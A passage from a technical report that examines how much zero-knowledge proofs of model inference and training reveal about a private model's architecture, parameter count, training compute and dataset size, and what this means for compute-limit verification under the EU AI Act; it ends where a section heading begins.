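Depth is particularly easy to read because compilers write repeated blocks out in full. ZKML unrolls loops and uses the same implementation for every layer of a given type, so the blocks come out nearly identical. It also requires fixed-length inputs for language models, which builds the text length into the circuit. Depth can also show up outside the circuit. In Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' proposed scheme, the developer commits to six tensors per layer at every training step but keeps the architecture private behind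 a hash. If the developer published these commitments one by one, Llama 3.1 405B would produce 756 per step, and the inspector could divide by six to find the number of layers. Publishing a single hash per step would avoid this.

Lookup tables identify the functions applied between the matrices. A table that pairs every x with max(0, x) represents ReLU. SwiGLU applies a smooth function to the output of one expanding matrix and multiplies the result by the output of the other. The inspector can recognize it from the table for that function, the third matrix and the extra multiplication. A table of inverse square roots points to normalization. LayerNorm and RMSNorm both use one, but only LayerNorm subtracts the average first, and that subtraction appears in the constraints.

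The fixed-point scale reveals the precision used in the proof, but not the precision used in training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that existing systems convert the model to fixed-point arithmetic before proving, whereas GPUs train in floating-point formats such as BF16.

### How much can the inspector infer from less?

Padding each dimension to a power of two makes these results less precise, as it does with what the inspector can learn from proof length. Each real dimension could be anywhere from just over half the padded value to the full value. If the depth is still visible, the inspector can narrow the parameter count to between about 121 and 482 billion, a factor of four, but can't determine the model's proportions.

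Now suppose that the inspector sees no shapes, only the total size of the circuit. Take a forward pass on one token, count one constraint for each multiplication by a weight in a matrix, and ignore everything else. For a model with L layers, width d, feed-forward width f, k outputs in each key or value matrix and a vocabulary of V tokens, the total is

N = L(2d² + 2dk + 3df) + Vd.

The input vocabulary table doesn't count, because the model only looks up a row in it. For Llama 3.1 405B, N is 403,747,897,344.

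How many other models would have the same N? As a test, take every model with a width that is a multiple of 1,024 between 8,192 and 32,768 and a depth between 60 and 200 layers. Keep the other features as in Llama 3.1, including the ratio of 3.25 between the feed-forward width and the width. This gives 25 × 141 = 3,525 candidates. Writing the width as 1,024m turns the equation for N into

m × (L(47m + 8) + 501) = 1,540,176,

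so m must divide 1,540,176. Between 8 and 32, the divisors are 8, 11, 12, 16, 22 and 24. Only m = 16 gives a whole number of layers, and that number is 126. The exact constraint count has singled out Llama 3.1 from 3,525 candidates.

If the developer discloses only that the circuit fits into 2³⁹ constraints and not into 2³⁸, then 801 of the candidates remain. Their widths run from 11,264 to 27,648. The table shows what happens when the inspector also has to guess other features:

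| What the inspector knows | What the inspector has to find | Candidates that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Exact count | Width and depth | 1 |
| Exact count | Width, depth and a vocabulary between 32,000 and 256,000 | 2 |
| Exact count | Width, depth, feed-forward width and number of key-value heads | 12 |
| Power of two | Width and depth | 801 |
| Power of two | Width, depth and feed-forward width | Tens of thousands |

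In the third and fifth rows, the feed-forward width can be any multiple of 1,024 from two to four times the model's width. In the third row, the number of key-value heads can be any power of two from 8 to 128. All 12 candidates in that row have a width of 16,384 and depths between 105 and 180. A developer who withholds the shapes but publishes the exact count therefore reveals nearly as much as the shapes would. Rounding the count up to a power of two hides the model's proportions much better, although the inspector still learns its approximate size.

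This test gives the inspector a formula for the count, which they may not have in practice. Real circuits also contain range checks, rounding and lookups, and toolkits differ greatly in how many they add. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits*, compiled the same networks with ZKML and with EZKL, the halo2-based toolkit described earlier. LeNet-5, a small network that recognizes digits, had 338,100 constraints in ZKML and 2.2 million in EZKL. An even simpler digit recognizer had 6,300 in ZKML and 416,500 in EZKL. An inspector who doesn't know the toolkit can therefore learn little about the architecture from a constraint count.

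The constraint count also depends on how the circuit checks matrix products. ZKML can use Freivalds' algorithm, which avoids repeating the full multiplication. To check that B = WA, the prover commits to the matrices, receives a random vector r, and shows that Br = W(Ar). For a 16,384 × 16,384 weight matrix and a text of 512 tokens, the full product takes about 137 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 285 million, of which 268 million come from using each weight once. With short texts, the constraint count is therefore close to the number of parameters, so an inspector can read the approximate model size almost directly from it.

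Proof length from a PLONK-type system is a much poorer guide, because it depends on columns and lookups. With the KZG commitment scheme, Chen and colleagues' proof for a Twitter recommendation model with 48.1 million parameters was only 4 per cent longer than their proof for a digit recognizer with 8,100. Their proof for an image classifier with 280,900 parameters was more than twice as long as either.

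### A practical example with EZKL

With EZKL, some of these facts reach the inspector in ordinary files. According to EZKL's *Setup* page, the developer generates a settings.json file from a model in the ONNX format. The developer can then calibrate the settings, compile the model and create the proving and verifying keys. The verification function in EZKL's Python reference takes the proof, the settings file, the verifying key and the setup string, so the inspector doesn't need the ONNX file or the compiled circuit.

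The settings start from a list of run arguments, several of which disclose something about the model:

| Argument | What it sets | What the inspector learns |
|---|---|---|
| logrows | Logarithm of the number of rows | Upper limit on the length of the circuit |
| input_scale, param_scale | Fixed-point scales of inputs and weights | Precision of the proof |
| lookup_range | Smallest and largest input to the lookup table | Range of values that the circuit allows for |
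| num_inner_cols | Number of inner columns used for the lookup table | Part of the circuit's layout |
| variables | Sizes such as batch_size=1 | Batch size, if the developer sets it here |
| param_visibility | Whether weights are public, private, hashed or fixed | How the circuit treats the weights |

Suppose an inspector has a settings file with logrows of 20, both scales at 7 and a lookup range from −32,768 to 32,768. The logrows value means that the circuit has 2²⁰ rows, or about a million. EZKL treats the scale as an exponent, so a scale of 7 means that it stores values in steps of 1/128. If the inputs to the lookup table use this scale too, the circuit can handle activations between −256 and 256.

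None of these arguments lists the layers, but an inspector can still test guesses about the width and depth. They write an ONNX model with the suspected architecture and random weights, compile it with the developer's own settings file, run the setup and compare the resulting verifying key with the real one. A correct guess produces the same key if the weights are private, nothing in the circuit depends on their values, and the software version and setup string are the same. Each guess takes one run of the setup, so testing twelve candidates, as in the test above, would be a small job for any model that EZKL can handle.

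The developer should also read the complete settings file before sending it, since the run arguments are only its starting point. If the developer wants a blockchain to check the proofs, EZKL builds the verifying contract from the verifying key and the settings file. Anyone who can read the contract, not just the inspector, can then test guesses.

The example in EZKL's *Getting Started* guide sets the visibility of the weights, param_visibility, to "fixed", and explains that every proof then uses the same committed weights. This helps show that a model hasn't changed. However, if the weights end up in the circuit's fixed columns, the unblinded commitments in the verifying key also cover them, and an inspector can compile a published model and check whether its commitments match.

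### Circuits that depend on the weights

The weights belong to the witness, but this keeps them hidden only if the circuit does not depend on their values. A compiler that looks at the real weights can often build a smaller circuit, for instance by leaving out multiplications by zero. Because the circuit is public, the inspector can then learn something about the weights from its shape.

TeleSparse does this in two ways. Its first technique is pruning, which sets less important weights to zero. Maheri and colleagues put the weights of a layer in a fixed column, one per row, and drop every row whose weight is zero. Consider a layer with three inputs, two outputs and these weights:

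- first output: 3, 0, 2
- second output: 0, 0, 5

The full circuit has six rows, one per weight. The pruned circuit has three rows, the first using the first input and the other two using the third. An inspector who can read the wiring knows which three weights are zero, but not the values of the other three.

If half the weights in a model are zero, the positions of the zeros can carry up to one bit per weight, or 268 million bits (about 34 megabytes) for a single 16,384 × 16,384 matrix. The positions may also depend on private data, since both of the pruning methods in Maheri and colleagues' work use calibration examples. An inspector with the complete circuit can read off every position. An inspector who has only the number of occupied rows learns just how many weights are non-zero, and one who has the verifying key can check a guess about the whole pattern.

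Maheri and colleagues prove that dropping the rows is sound, meaning that it does not help a dishonest developer prove a false result. That theorem does not cover privacy, and they separately analyse the risk that an inspector could try to extract information about the weights from the proof. They call the weights a private input, but their construction places the weights in a fixed column whose commitment is part of the verifying key.

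The second technique, teleportation, makes the lookup tables smaller. If the developer halves the weights leading into a ReLU neuron and doubles the weights leading out, the network's output doesn't change. The input to the activation function is then half as large, so a table with half the range is enough. TeleSparse searches for scaling factors that narrow the range across the whole network. The table's size therefore depends on the real weights, but it reveals far less than pruning does. If the size could be any power of two from 2¹² to 2²⁴, there are 13 possibilities, so the inspector learns less than four bits.

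Developers have a strong reason to accept such optimizations. The abstract of *TeleSparse* reports 67 per cent less memory and 46 per cent less proving time, with a loss of about one percentage point in accuracy. The paper's introduction swaps the two figures, so it is uncertain which applies to memory and which to proving time, but both savings are large.

The tool by Xue and colleagues removes constraints that the rest of the circuit already enforces. For example, if one constraint limits a value to between 0 and 100 and another limits the same value to between 0 and 255, the second can be removed without allowing any new witness. The tool found redundant constraints in every circuit tested, and removed 25.5 per cent of the constraints on average and up to 48.7 per cent.

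These removals can leak information about the weights if the tool has access to them. Suppose a circuit multiplies an input between 0 and 10 by a weight, then checks that the result lies between 0 and 255. If the tool had access to the weight and it was 3, the tool could drop the check, because the result can't exceed 30. But an inspector who noticed the missing check could conclude that the weight was between 0 and 25. Xue and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the tool has no access to the weights, which sit in private columns, and by using no weight-specific optimizations. The removals then depend only on the architecture, the table ranges and other public constants.

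The assumption fails if the developer puts the weights in fixed columns, because the analysis starts from known constants. The tool also can't remove a dependence that is already in the circuit it receives. Xue and colleagues mention in passing that the ZKML circuits they tested embed only non-zero weights. If so, the positions of the zeros affected those circuits before the tool ran.

As Chen and colleagues describe it, ZKML's layout optimizer takes a model specification and benchmarks for the proving hardware. It generates possible layouts, simulates each to find the number of rows, estimates the proving time and picks the fastest. This procedure doesn't use the values of the weights, so two models with the same architecture, numerical scale and table ranges should get the same layout on the same machine. The layout does depend on the hardware, so an inspector might learn something from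 it about the machine the developer planned to use for proving.

The weights can still affect ZKML's layout indirectly through the lookup tables. A table can't have more rows than the circuit, so a model with unusually large activations may need a longer circuit or a coarser scale. The weights can also affect the layout in EZKL, where the calibration function takes the real model and a file of sample data, and multiplies the lookup range by a safety margin. An inspector who knows the margin can estimate the largest value that came up during calibration. That single number depends on both the weights and the data, and is unlikely to matter much. The developer can avoid revealing it by fixing the range in advance for every model of a given architecture, though this makes the table larger for most of them.

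To check for all of these effects without analysing the compiler, a developer can compile the model once with the real weights and once with random non-zero weights of the same shapes, then compare the settings files, constraint counts and verifying keys. Both runs must use the same software, arguments and calibration procedure. Apart from incidental differences such as timestamps, any mismatch means that the circuit depends on the weights. A match is weaker evidence, because a rounded figure such as the number of rows can hide a small difference, so repeating the test with several sets of random weights, including some with many zeros, is worthwhile.

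## Estimating training scale from step counts, counters and proving time

The circuit for one training step shows how large the model is, but the scale of a run also depends on how much text the developer used. To estimate that, the inspector needs the number of tokens per step and the number of steps. The length of a layered sumcheck proof gives the number of tokens per step to within a factor of two. The number of steps can appear in several places.

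### Where the number of steps appears

The inspector gets the exact figure by counting separate step proofs, or from the inputs to a folding scheme such as Nova.

Proof length doesn't reveal the number of training iterations in recursive systems such as Kaizen, by Abbaszadeh and colleagues, because it stays the same however many iterations the proof covers. Li and Fan (2025), in *SUMMER*, achieve the same for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one element at a time. Their final proof takes up 165 kilobytes for a network with 12 million parameters. However, the statement being proved can still include the number of iterations. If it specifies only that the weights result from some number of steps, rather than from 930,000 steps, for example, the proof can't show that a developer kept to a limit on training compute. A reviewer should therefore look for the count among the inputs to the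 checking procedure.

In the scheme that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose, the developer publishes a commitment at every training step. Each link in the resulting hash chain also covers the previous link and the step number, so the developer can't drop or reorder steps later. At the end, the inspector signs a message containing the number of steps and the last link, which makes the number of steps public. A network device between the machines also observes the exchanges that each step requires, and would expose a run with more steps than links.

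Because the links appear during training, the inspector can also see how long each step takes. Suppose a new link appears every 6.2 seconds, and the inspector knows that the run uses 16,384 H100 chips, the number Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give for Llama 3.1 405B. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, one step takes about 4.1 × 10¹⁹ operations. If the inspector knows only that the rate is between 3 and 5 × 10¹⁴, the estimate ranges from 3.0 to 5.1 × 10¹⁹. Publishing the links once a day would not hide the average step time, because the inspector could divide the length of a day by the number of new links.

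### The size of the dataset

The commitment to the training data can reveal the size of the dataset. A developer can commit to a dataset with a Merkle tree, by hashing each record and then hashing the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains. The root has the same length for any dataset, but to show that a record belongs to the tree, the developer supplies one hash per level. If the inspector sees 31 hashes, the tree has more than 2³⁰ and at most 2³¹ records. With 8,192 tokens in each record, the dataset has between 8.8 and 17.6 trillion tokens. The developer can hide the hashes by checking them inside a zero-knowledge proof, but their number still affects the size of the circuit.

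Random sampling can reveal the exact number of training records to the inspector. The scheme by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues starts with a "genesis proof", in which the inspector picks random positions in the committed dataset and the developer proves one training step on the records found there. They don't list the dataset's size among the public values, but the inspector seems to need it to pick positions at random.

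The dataset's size equals the amount of training text only if the developer uses every record once. A developer could train on data outside the tree, but this is hard to hide from an inspector who can check random batches. If the developer trained on twice as much data as the tree contains, half the checks would fail, so seven random checks would have about a 99 per cent chance of detecting the deception.

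### Six operations per parameter and token

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Training one takes about

C = 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and an operation is one multiplication or one addition. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The two products in the backward pass add another four operations.

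Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which matches the figure that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues quote from Meta's report.

The rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention step, which grow with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B and texts of 8,192 tokens, they would add about 8 per cent to the estimate if every token were compared with every other, and about half that if each token were compared only with earlier ones. An inspector would make a much larger error by entering the total parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Kimi K2 has about 1 trillion parameters but uses roughly 32 billion per token, so entering the total would overestimate the compute by a factor of about 30.

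An inspector has to apply the rule in reverse, using incomplete evidence. Suppose the developer of Llama 3.1 405B had used batches of 2²⁴ tokens (about 16.8 million) throughout the run. Training would have taken about 930,000 steps. The table shows what the inspector could conclude from different combinations of evidence, assuming that each record in the data tree holds 8,192 tokens and that the developer used each record once.

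| What the inspector holds | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix shapes, step count, batch size from proof length | 406 billion | 7.8 to 15.6 trillion | 1.9 to 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Matrix shapes, data tree with 31 levels | 406 billion | 8.8 to 17.6 trillion | 2.1 to 4.3 × 10²⁵ |
| All of the above | 406 billion | 8.8 to 15.6 trillion | 2.1 to 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Shapes padded to powers of two, step count, batch size from proof length | 121 to 482 billion | 7.8 to 15.6 trillion | 0.6 to 4.5 × 10²⁵ |

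Whether such a range is narrow enough depends on the question. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than about 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. A US executive order, revoked in 2025, set a threshold of 10²⁶. The evidence in any of the first three rows places the model between the two thresholds. With padded shapes, the inspector can't tell whether the run exceeded the EU threshold.

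### A public compute counter

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to make thresholds like these enforceable, since regulators currently rely on what developers report. Before training, the developer commits to a maximum number of operations. Each step proof then carries a public running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + f(t), with F(t) ≤ F_max.

Here, f(t) is the number of operations in step t, which the proof computes from a private specification of the model and training procedure. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that an inspector can infer only the number of layers and the model's "approximate scale" from public metadata. However, an inspector can learn more than that from the counter by subtraction.

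The difference between two successive totals is f(t). If the proofs cover only some of the steps, the inspector can divide the difference between two totals by the number of steps between them. By the rule above, f(t) is 6 × N × B, where B is the number of tokens in the batch, so an inspector who knows B can divide f(t) by 6 × B to get N, the number of parameters. For Llama 3.1 405B with batches of 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) tokens, f(t) is about 4.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, which gives about 406 billion parameters.

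An inspector who doesn't know the batch size can try likely values. Powers of two are common, and each gives a different model:

- 2²² tokens: 1.6 trillion parameters
- 2²³ tokens: 812 billion
- 2²⁴ tokens: 406 billion
- 2²⁵ tokens: 203 billion

If the counter is exact, the inspector may be able to eliminate the wrong batch sizes. Suppose the counter adds six operations for each matrix weight and token and ignores attention. The inspector knows that the model has 126 layers, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues concede is visible, and guesses that its proportions and vocabulary are those of Llama 3.1. A batch of 2²⁴ tokens then gives a width of exactly 16,384. The other three batch sizes would need widths of about 32,900, 23,200 and 11,500. Model widths are usually multiples of 1,024, and none of these is, so the inspector can infer both the batch size and the width. If the counter included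 attention, the text length would be another unknown, but developers tend to choose powers of two for that too.

The genesis proof covers one training step on a batch whose size the inspector knows. If the counter includes this step, the inspector could work out the batch size of the real run by comparing the number of operations in this step and a later one. For example, if the genesis step uses 128 records and a normal step takes 16 times as many operations, the normal batch has 2,048 records of the same length.

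Changes in the increment also reveal the training schedule. If f(t) suddenly doubles, the developer has probably doubled the batch size. A smaller jump might mean longer texts, which add work in the attention step.

Even without the counter, the inspector may be able to estimate the scale fairly precisely. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention the storage footprint as one source of information. In their scheme, the developer keeps the weights from recent steps so that the inspector can ask about them. For Llama 3.1 405B, the last 100 steps take up 81 terabytes. An inspector who knows the number of steps stored and that each weight takes two bytes can calculate 81 trillion ÷ 100 ÷ 2 = 405 billion parameters. In practice, the developer would have spare capacity, so the size of the storage system gives only an upper limit on the parameter count.

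None of this violates the scheme's definition of privacy, which doesn't protect public information. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list that information as commitments, hyperparameters, the length of training, tags from the network device, proof sizes, the positions sampled and whether the inspector accepted. The running total is not on the list, but the scheme makes it public, so the simulator would have to receive it too. A proof that reveals the parameter count through the counter could therefore still meet the definition.

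The definition also doesn't make clear whether the batch size is private. The private specification contains it, but the public hyperparameters include the "training schedule". If that schedule gives the batch size, the inspector can read it there instead of guessing.

The developer could prove compliance with a limit without a public counter. They would publish a hiding commitment to the running total and prove only that the committed value increased correctly and is below F_max. This fits the general form of the scheme, which allows claims that some function of the run is at most y as well as claims that it equals y.

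The limit can still reveal the size of a run if it is close to the actual total. With 930,000 steps and a limit of 4 × 10²⁵ operations, the average step can use at most 4.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, only 5 per cent above the true value. With a limit of 10²⁶, the inspector could conclude only that a model with batches of 2²⁴ tokens has at most about 1.07 trillion parameters. A developer who wants to hide the size of a run should therefore commit to the regulatory threshold instead of their own forecast.

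### Proving time and the size of the circuit

A larger circuit takes longer to prove. If the inspector knows the developer's hardware and proving software, they can estimate the number of constraints as

constraints = time × number of chips × constraints per second per chip.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their proof of one complete training step of Llama 3.1 405B would have about 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints. They assume that each chip proves a million constraints per second, so 1,024 chips would take about seven hours. An inspector who measured seven hours and knew the number of chips and their speed could calculate the number of constraints almost exactly. But 16,384 chips would finish the same proof in about 25 minutes, so an inspector who didn't know which cluster was used could get the number of constraints wrong by a factor of 16.

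Prover speed matters even more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues compare earlier systems for proving inference, including ZKML, which took about an hour for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters, and zkLLM, which handled 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Per parameter, zkLLM was more than 600 times as fast, partly because it ran on GPUs. An hour of proving could therefore correspond to a model with 81 million parameters or one with over 50 billion, depending on the system.

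An inspector with the same software can reduce this error by timing it on a known circuit. Until someone does this for the scheme of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, its figures remain rough. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a million constraints per second may be optimistic, and that one multiplication and addition could take 50 to 150 constraints instead of the 90 they assume.

Converting constraints to parameters adds another error, which depends on the type of proof. If the work is proportional to the number of weights, a 10 per cent error in the time leads to an error of about 10 per cent in the parameter count. But the sampled-step proofs in this scheme check 4,605 entries in each matrix product, however large the matrix is, so a wider model needs more constraints per entry but doesn't add entries. Going by the published breakdown of constraints, doubling every width while keeping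 the text length and the size of each attention head the same would multiply the constraints by about 1.7 and roughly quadruple the parameters. Even if the inspector knows the depth, a 10 per cent error in the time then becomes an error of about 25 per cent in the parameter count.

Proving time can also reveal the step count that a recursive proof hides. The prover by Li and Fan takes 70.1 seconds per iteration for a network with 12 million parameters. Ten thousand iterations would take one machine about eight days, and a hundred thousand would take 81 days, although the final proof would be no larger. An inspector who knows when the developer started proving can estimate the number of iterations from the delivery date.

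This estimate will be too high if the developer finishes early and waits before sending the proof, and too low if the developer uses more machines than the inspector thinks and proves several steps at once.

### When proving time depends on secret values

The proving times discussed so far depend only on the circuit and the hardware, not on the weights. Some provers also run faster for certain secret values, so their timing can reveal part of the witness. The best evidence for this comes from cryptocurrencies.

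In *Remote Side-Channel Attacks on Anonymous Transactions*, Tramer, Boneh and Paterson (2020) measured how long software for the privacy coin Zcash took to generate proofs and plotted the time against the hidden transaction amount. The two were clearly related, and Stanford University's summary page of the same title describes the correlation as strong.

Tramer explains the cause in *Linking anonymous transactions via remote side-channel attacks*, a talk on the same work. The prover multiplies secret numbers by points on an elliptic curve and adds up the results. Many of these numbers are individual bits of the secrets, including the amount. Zeros add nothing to the sum, so the software skips them, and proving time depends on the number of ones. An amount of 7 is 111 in binary and takes three additions, while 8 is 1000 and takes one. Larger amounts tend to contain more ones, which explains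 the correlation, but the time doesn't determine the amount.

To use this leak, an attacker has to know when the prover started. Tramer considers this difficult from a distance, but possible if someone makes payments at regular intervals or sends their secrets to a remote proving service. Small timing differences can be detected over a network. In a separate attack on Zcash's wallet software, which didn't involve proving time, a machine in London detected a difference of about 1.5 milliseconds in the response times of a machine in Zurich.

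An audit of Penumbra, another system for private transactions, found a similar effect in a Groth16 prover. Zellic's *Timing side channel in Groth16 proof generation* compares proofs for spending one unit with proofs for spending zero. Proving took 341.16 milliseconds on average for one unit and 334.80 for zero, although the finding's opening sentence mistakenly reverses this. Both circuits had 34,630 constraints, so circuit size can't explain the difference.

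The difference was less than 2 per cent, but it was statistically significant over 100 measurements of each kind. Individual runs probably varied by several milliseconds, so an attacker would learn little from a single proof. Zellic rated the finding as informational and unlikely to be exploited, and noted that the effect might be unusually large for this type of proof because of how Penumbra handles dummy payments. It saw a possible risk where software starts proving automatically in response to network traffic, because an attacker would then know the starting time. Penumbra Labs acknowledged the issue but considered it outside its threat model.

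ReLU turns every negative activation into zero, so a neural network prover that skipped zeros would skip many, and its proving time could reveal what share of the activations was zero. This would be much less serious than leaking a payment amount, because an inspector who can measure the time to one part in a thousand learns at most about ten bits. That could be a large part of a secret amount, but it is almost nothing compared with 405 billion weights.

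The risk increases if the inspector can request many proofs and choose what they cover. For example, the inspector could compare proving times for different batches to find out which texts activate more of the network. Sampled-step proofs are more exposed to this than a single proof of a whole run, because the inspector picks the steps and may request thousands of proofs.

### Attacks through a shared processor

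An attacker who can run software on the developer's machine can learn much more than the total time. *Cache Timing Leakages in Zero-Knowledge Protocols* (Mukherjee, Rechberger and Schofnegger, 2025) examines attacks on the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor that several programs share. On a typical Intel processor, reading a value from the cache takes 3 to 40 clock cycles, depending on the cache level, while reading from main memory can take 300. In one type of attack, the attacker removes part of a shared software library from the cache, waits, and then reads it. If this read is fast, the prover must have used that part in the meantime.

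Mukherjee and colleagues found potential timing leaks in several commonly used libraries for finite-field arithmetic, including ark-ff, ff and the Python library galois. Hash functions that use these libraries can have the same leaks. Poseidon, for example, performs the same sequence of steps for every input, but the time its arithmetic takes may still vary with the input. Another hash function, Reinforced Concrete, uses a lookup table, and the positions it reads can depend on the secret input even if the arithmetic is safe. An attacker who observes the timing or the table reads may be able to recover the input.

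This matters for training because hashing often involves the secret data directly. In the scheme by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer uses Poseidon to commit to tensors at every step. The hashing normally runs on the GPU, which the cache attacks on CPUs don't cover, but the scheme also lets the developer move it to a CPU. An inspector who receives only files can't carry out a cache attack, but an inspector whose monitoring software runs on the developer's machines might be able to, and so might another customer on a shared cloud server.

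### What constant-time proving fixes

Constant-time software performs the same operations and reads the same memory locations whatever the secret values are. A constant-time version of the Zcash prover would carry out the additions for zeros as well as for ones, so its proving time would not depend on the witness. It would also protect against the cache attacks. Mukherjee and colleagues wrote constant-time versions of some standard field libraries and report that the overhead is relatively small. The overhead could be different for a complete neural-network prover, especially one that gains much of its speed by skipping zeros.

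Despite its name, constant-time proving still takes about twice as long for a model with twice as many layers, so the inspector can estimate the model's size from the proving time. To hide the size, the developer has to pad the computation or control when the inspector receives the proof.

Adding a random delay does not reliably hide the proving time. Tramer rejects it for cryptocurrency wallets because an attacker can repeat the measurement and average out the randomness. An inspector who receives many proofs of the same kind can do the same. If the developer delays each proof by a random time of up to 10 seconds, the average delay over 10,000 proofs varies by only about 0.03 seconds. An inspector who knows how the developer chooses the delays can subtract the average delay and recover the typical proving time.

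Tramer recommends that wallets act at fixed times instead, such as the start of every minute. A developer could likewise deliver proofs on dates agreed in advance, set late enough for the largest model the agreement covers. The delivery date then reveals only that the proof was ready by the deadline. For sampled-step proofs, the deadline would have to allow for the slowest permitted computation, so an inspector would have to wait longer for the answer to each challenge. The method also works only if the inspector can't watch the machines, because power use or network traffic could show when the proving stopped.

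## Deciding which disclosed facts need protection

An inspector who reads the circuit and counts the steps can learn almost everything about Llama 3.1 405B except its weights and training data. This would not hurt Meta today, because the model's architecture is public. A developer who keeps a model private may care a lot about protecting some of these facts and very little about others. Hiding a fact usually makes the proof require more computation, so the drafters of an agreement have to decide which facts are worth hiding.

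Whether a disclosed fact needs protection depends on who would receive it, what that recipient could do with it, and whether the claim being proved already reveals it. A proof that a training run stayed below a compute limit has to reveal something about compute, but it doesn't have to reveal the model's width. In the loss proofs of Liang and colleagues, by contrast, the architecture is part of the claim, so hiding it would mean proving a different claim.

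### What a recipient could do with each fact

Competitors would gain most from design details. A developer may have run many expensive experiments to choose a width, a number of experts, a batch schedule or a number format, and a competitor who learns the result can skip them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) classes model architectures as algorithms and notes that leading developers increasingly use proprietary ones. The paper describes a full declaration of how a developer used its chips as highly sensitive, because it would contain the weights and algorithms.

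A rival state might care more about scale. Total compute and training time together indicate how many chips a developer can devote to one model. Baker and colleagues regard declarations of who owns which computing clusters as less sensitive than declarations of how the clusters are used, although an adversary could choose military targets from ownership declarations. They point out that a similar risk did not stop the United States and the Soviet Union from telling each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

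The facts also depend on one another. If training takes six operations per parameter per token, a total of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations fits 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, but it also fits 203 billion parameters and 31 trillion tokens. Someone who knows only the total can't tell how the developer divided the compute between model size and data, which is a valuable design decision. Anyone who also learns the parameter count or the token count can calculate the other, so an agreement that publishes a dense model's exact compute and parameter count can't keep its token count secret.

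Limiting how much information leaves a data centre does little to protect an architecture. Baker and colleagues suggest that compliance tests should ideally output only a yes or a no, and warn that even kilobytes could leak algorithms. A model's basic shape takes up far less space than that. The depth, width, feed-forward width, number of heads, number of key-value heads and vocabulary size of Llama 3.1 405B fit into 67 bits, or about nine bytes, while the weights take up 810 gigabytes. A one-megabyte cap would stop an inspector from taking the weights but not the shape, so the drafters have to control the output's content as well as its size.

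### The dispute over architecture confidentiality

According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, Baker and colleagues list cost and the loss of architecture confidentiality among the drawbacks of zero-knowledge proofs. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) similarly says that proofs of training don't hide the training process, which is often a trade secret, because the public proof or checking procedure essentially encodes it.

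Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that this describes existing systems. Their design moves the architecture into a private specification, along with the number formats, batch size, random seeds and pattern of communication between machines. The inspector sees only a hash of this specification, and the same public checking program works for every model. They concede that the inspector can still infer the number of layers and the approximate scale, but say that developers already disclose both under the regulatory regimes the design is meant for.

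The two sides agree about ordinary proofs but disagree about what the new design still reveals. The reply depends on what regulators receive, which can be checked against the EU's rules.

### What EU regulators can see

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them. Annex XI lists the information for authorities, and Annex XII lists the information for downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own products. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes three measures that signatories take to meet these duties. One measure comes with the Commission's standard *Model Documentation Form*, which specifies how precise each figure must be for each recipient.

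The table shows what the form would contain for a model like Llama 3.1 405B. The training time assumes 16,384 H100 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

| Item | EU AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | General description, about 20 words | Same | Same |
| Parameters | 4.1 × 10¹¹ | 100 to 500 billion | 100 to 500 billion |
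| Training tokens | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹³ | Nothing |
| Training time | About 70 days and 1 million H100 days | 1 to 3 months | Nothing |
| Training compute | 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations | Order of magnitude, 10²⁵ | Nothing |
| Compute for an inference benchmark | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Nothing |

On scale, the reply largely holds for the AI Office, which can obtain the parameter count, the token count and the compute to two significant figures. But the AI Office has to request these numbers from the developer, for itself or for a national authority, and must state a legal basis and ask only for what is strictly necessary. Article 78 of the Act then requires the authorities to protect trade secrets.

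The reply that developers already disclose these facts is weaker for the number of layers, because the form has no field for it. A developer could describe the architecture as a dense transformer that processes text, then use the further 100 words on design specifications to explain the main choices without saying how many layers the model has. The form also has no fields for widths, numbers of experts or step counts, though a regulator might ask about any of these facts in an investigation.

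The law lists "the architecture and number of parameters" among the information for downstream providers (European Commission, *Annex 12*), but the form gives them only a size range. If the developer pads a circuit's dimensions to powers of two, an inspector can infer a range that is only slightly narrower, which for Llama 3.1 405B is 121 to 482 billion parameters. If the depth is not sensitive, the inspector would therefore learn little more about the model's size from such a circuit than downstream providers already know.

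The rounding in the form hides a model's parameter count less well than it appears to. National authorities receive only a range for the parameters, but they also receive the compute for an inference benchmark, such as generating 100,000 tokens, to two significant figures. At two operations per parameter per token, Llama 3.1 405B would need about 8.1 × 10¹⁶ operations for that benchmark. Dividing by 200,000 (two operations for each of the 100,000 tokens) gives back 405 billion parameters. Long texts would add some work for attention, but the authority could correct for that if it knew their length.

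For a mixture-of-experts model, the same calculation gives the number of parameters used for each token. The benchmark figure for Kimi K2 would be about 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations, which corresponds to 32 billion parameters per token. The AI Office, which also has the total parameter count of about 1 trillion, could conclude that the model uses roughly 3 per cent of its parameters for each token. It would still not know how many experts there are or how the model routes tokens to them.

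### A regulator is not a rival

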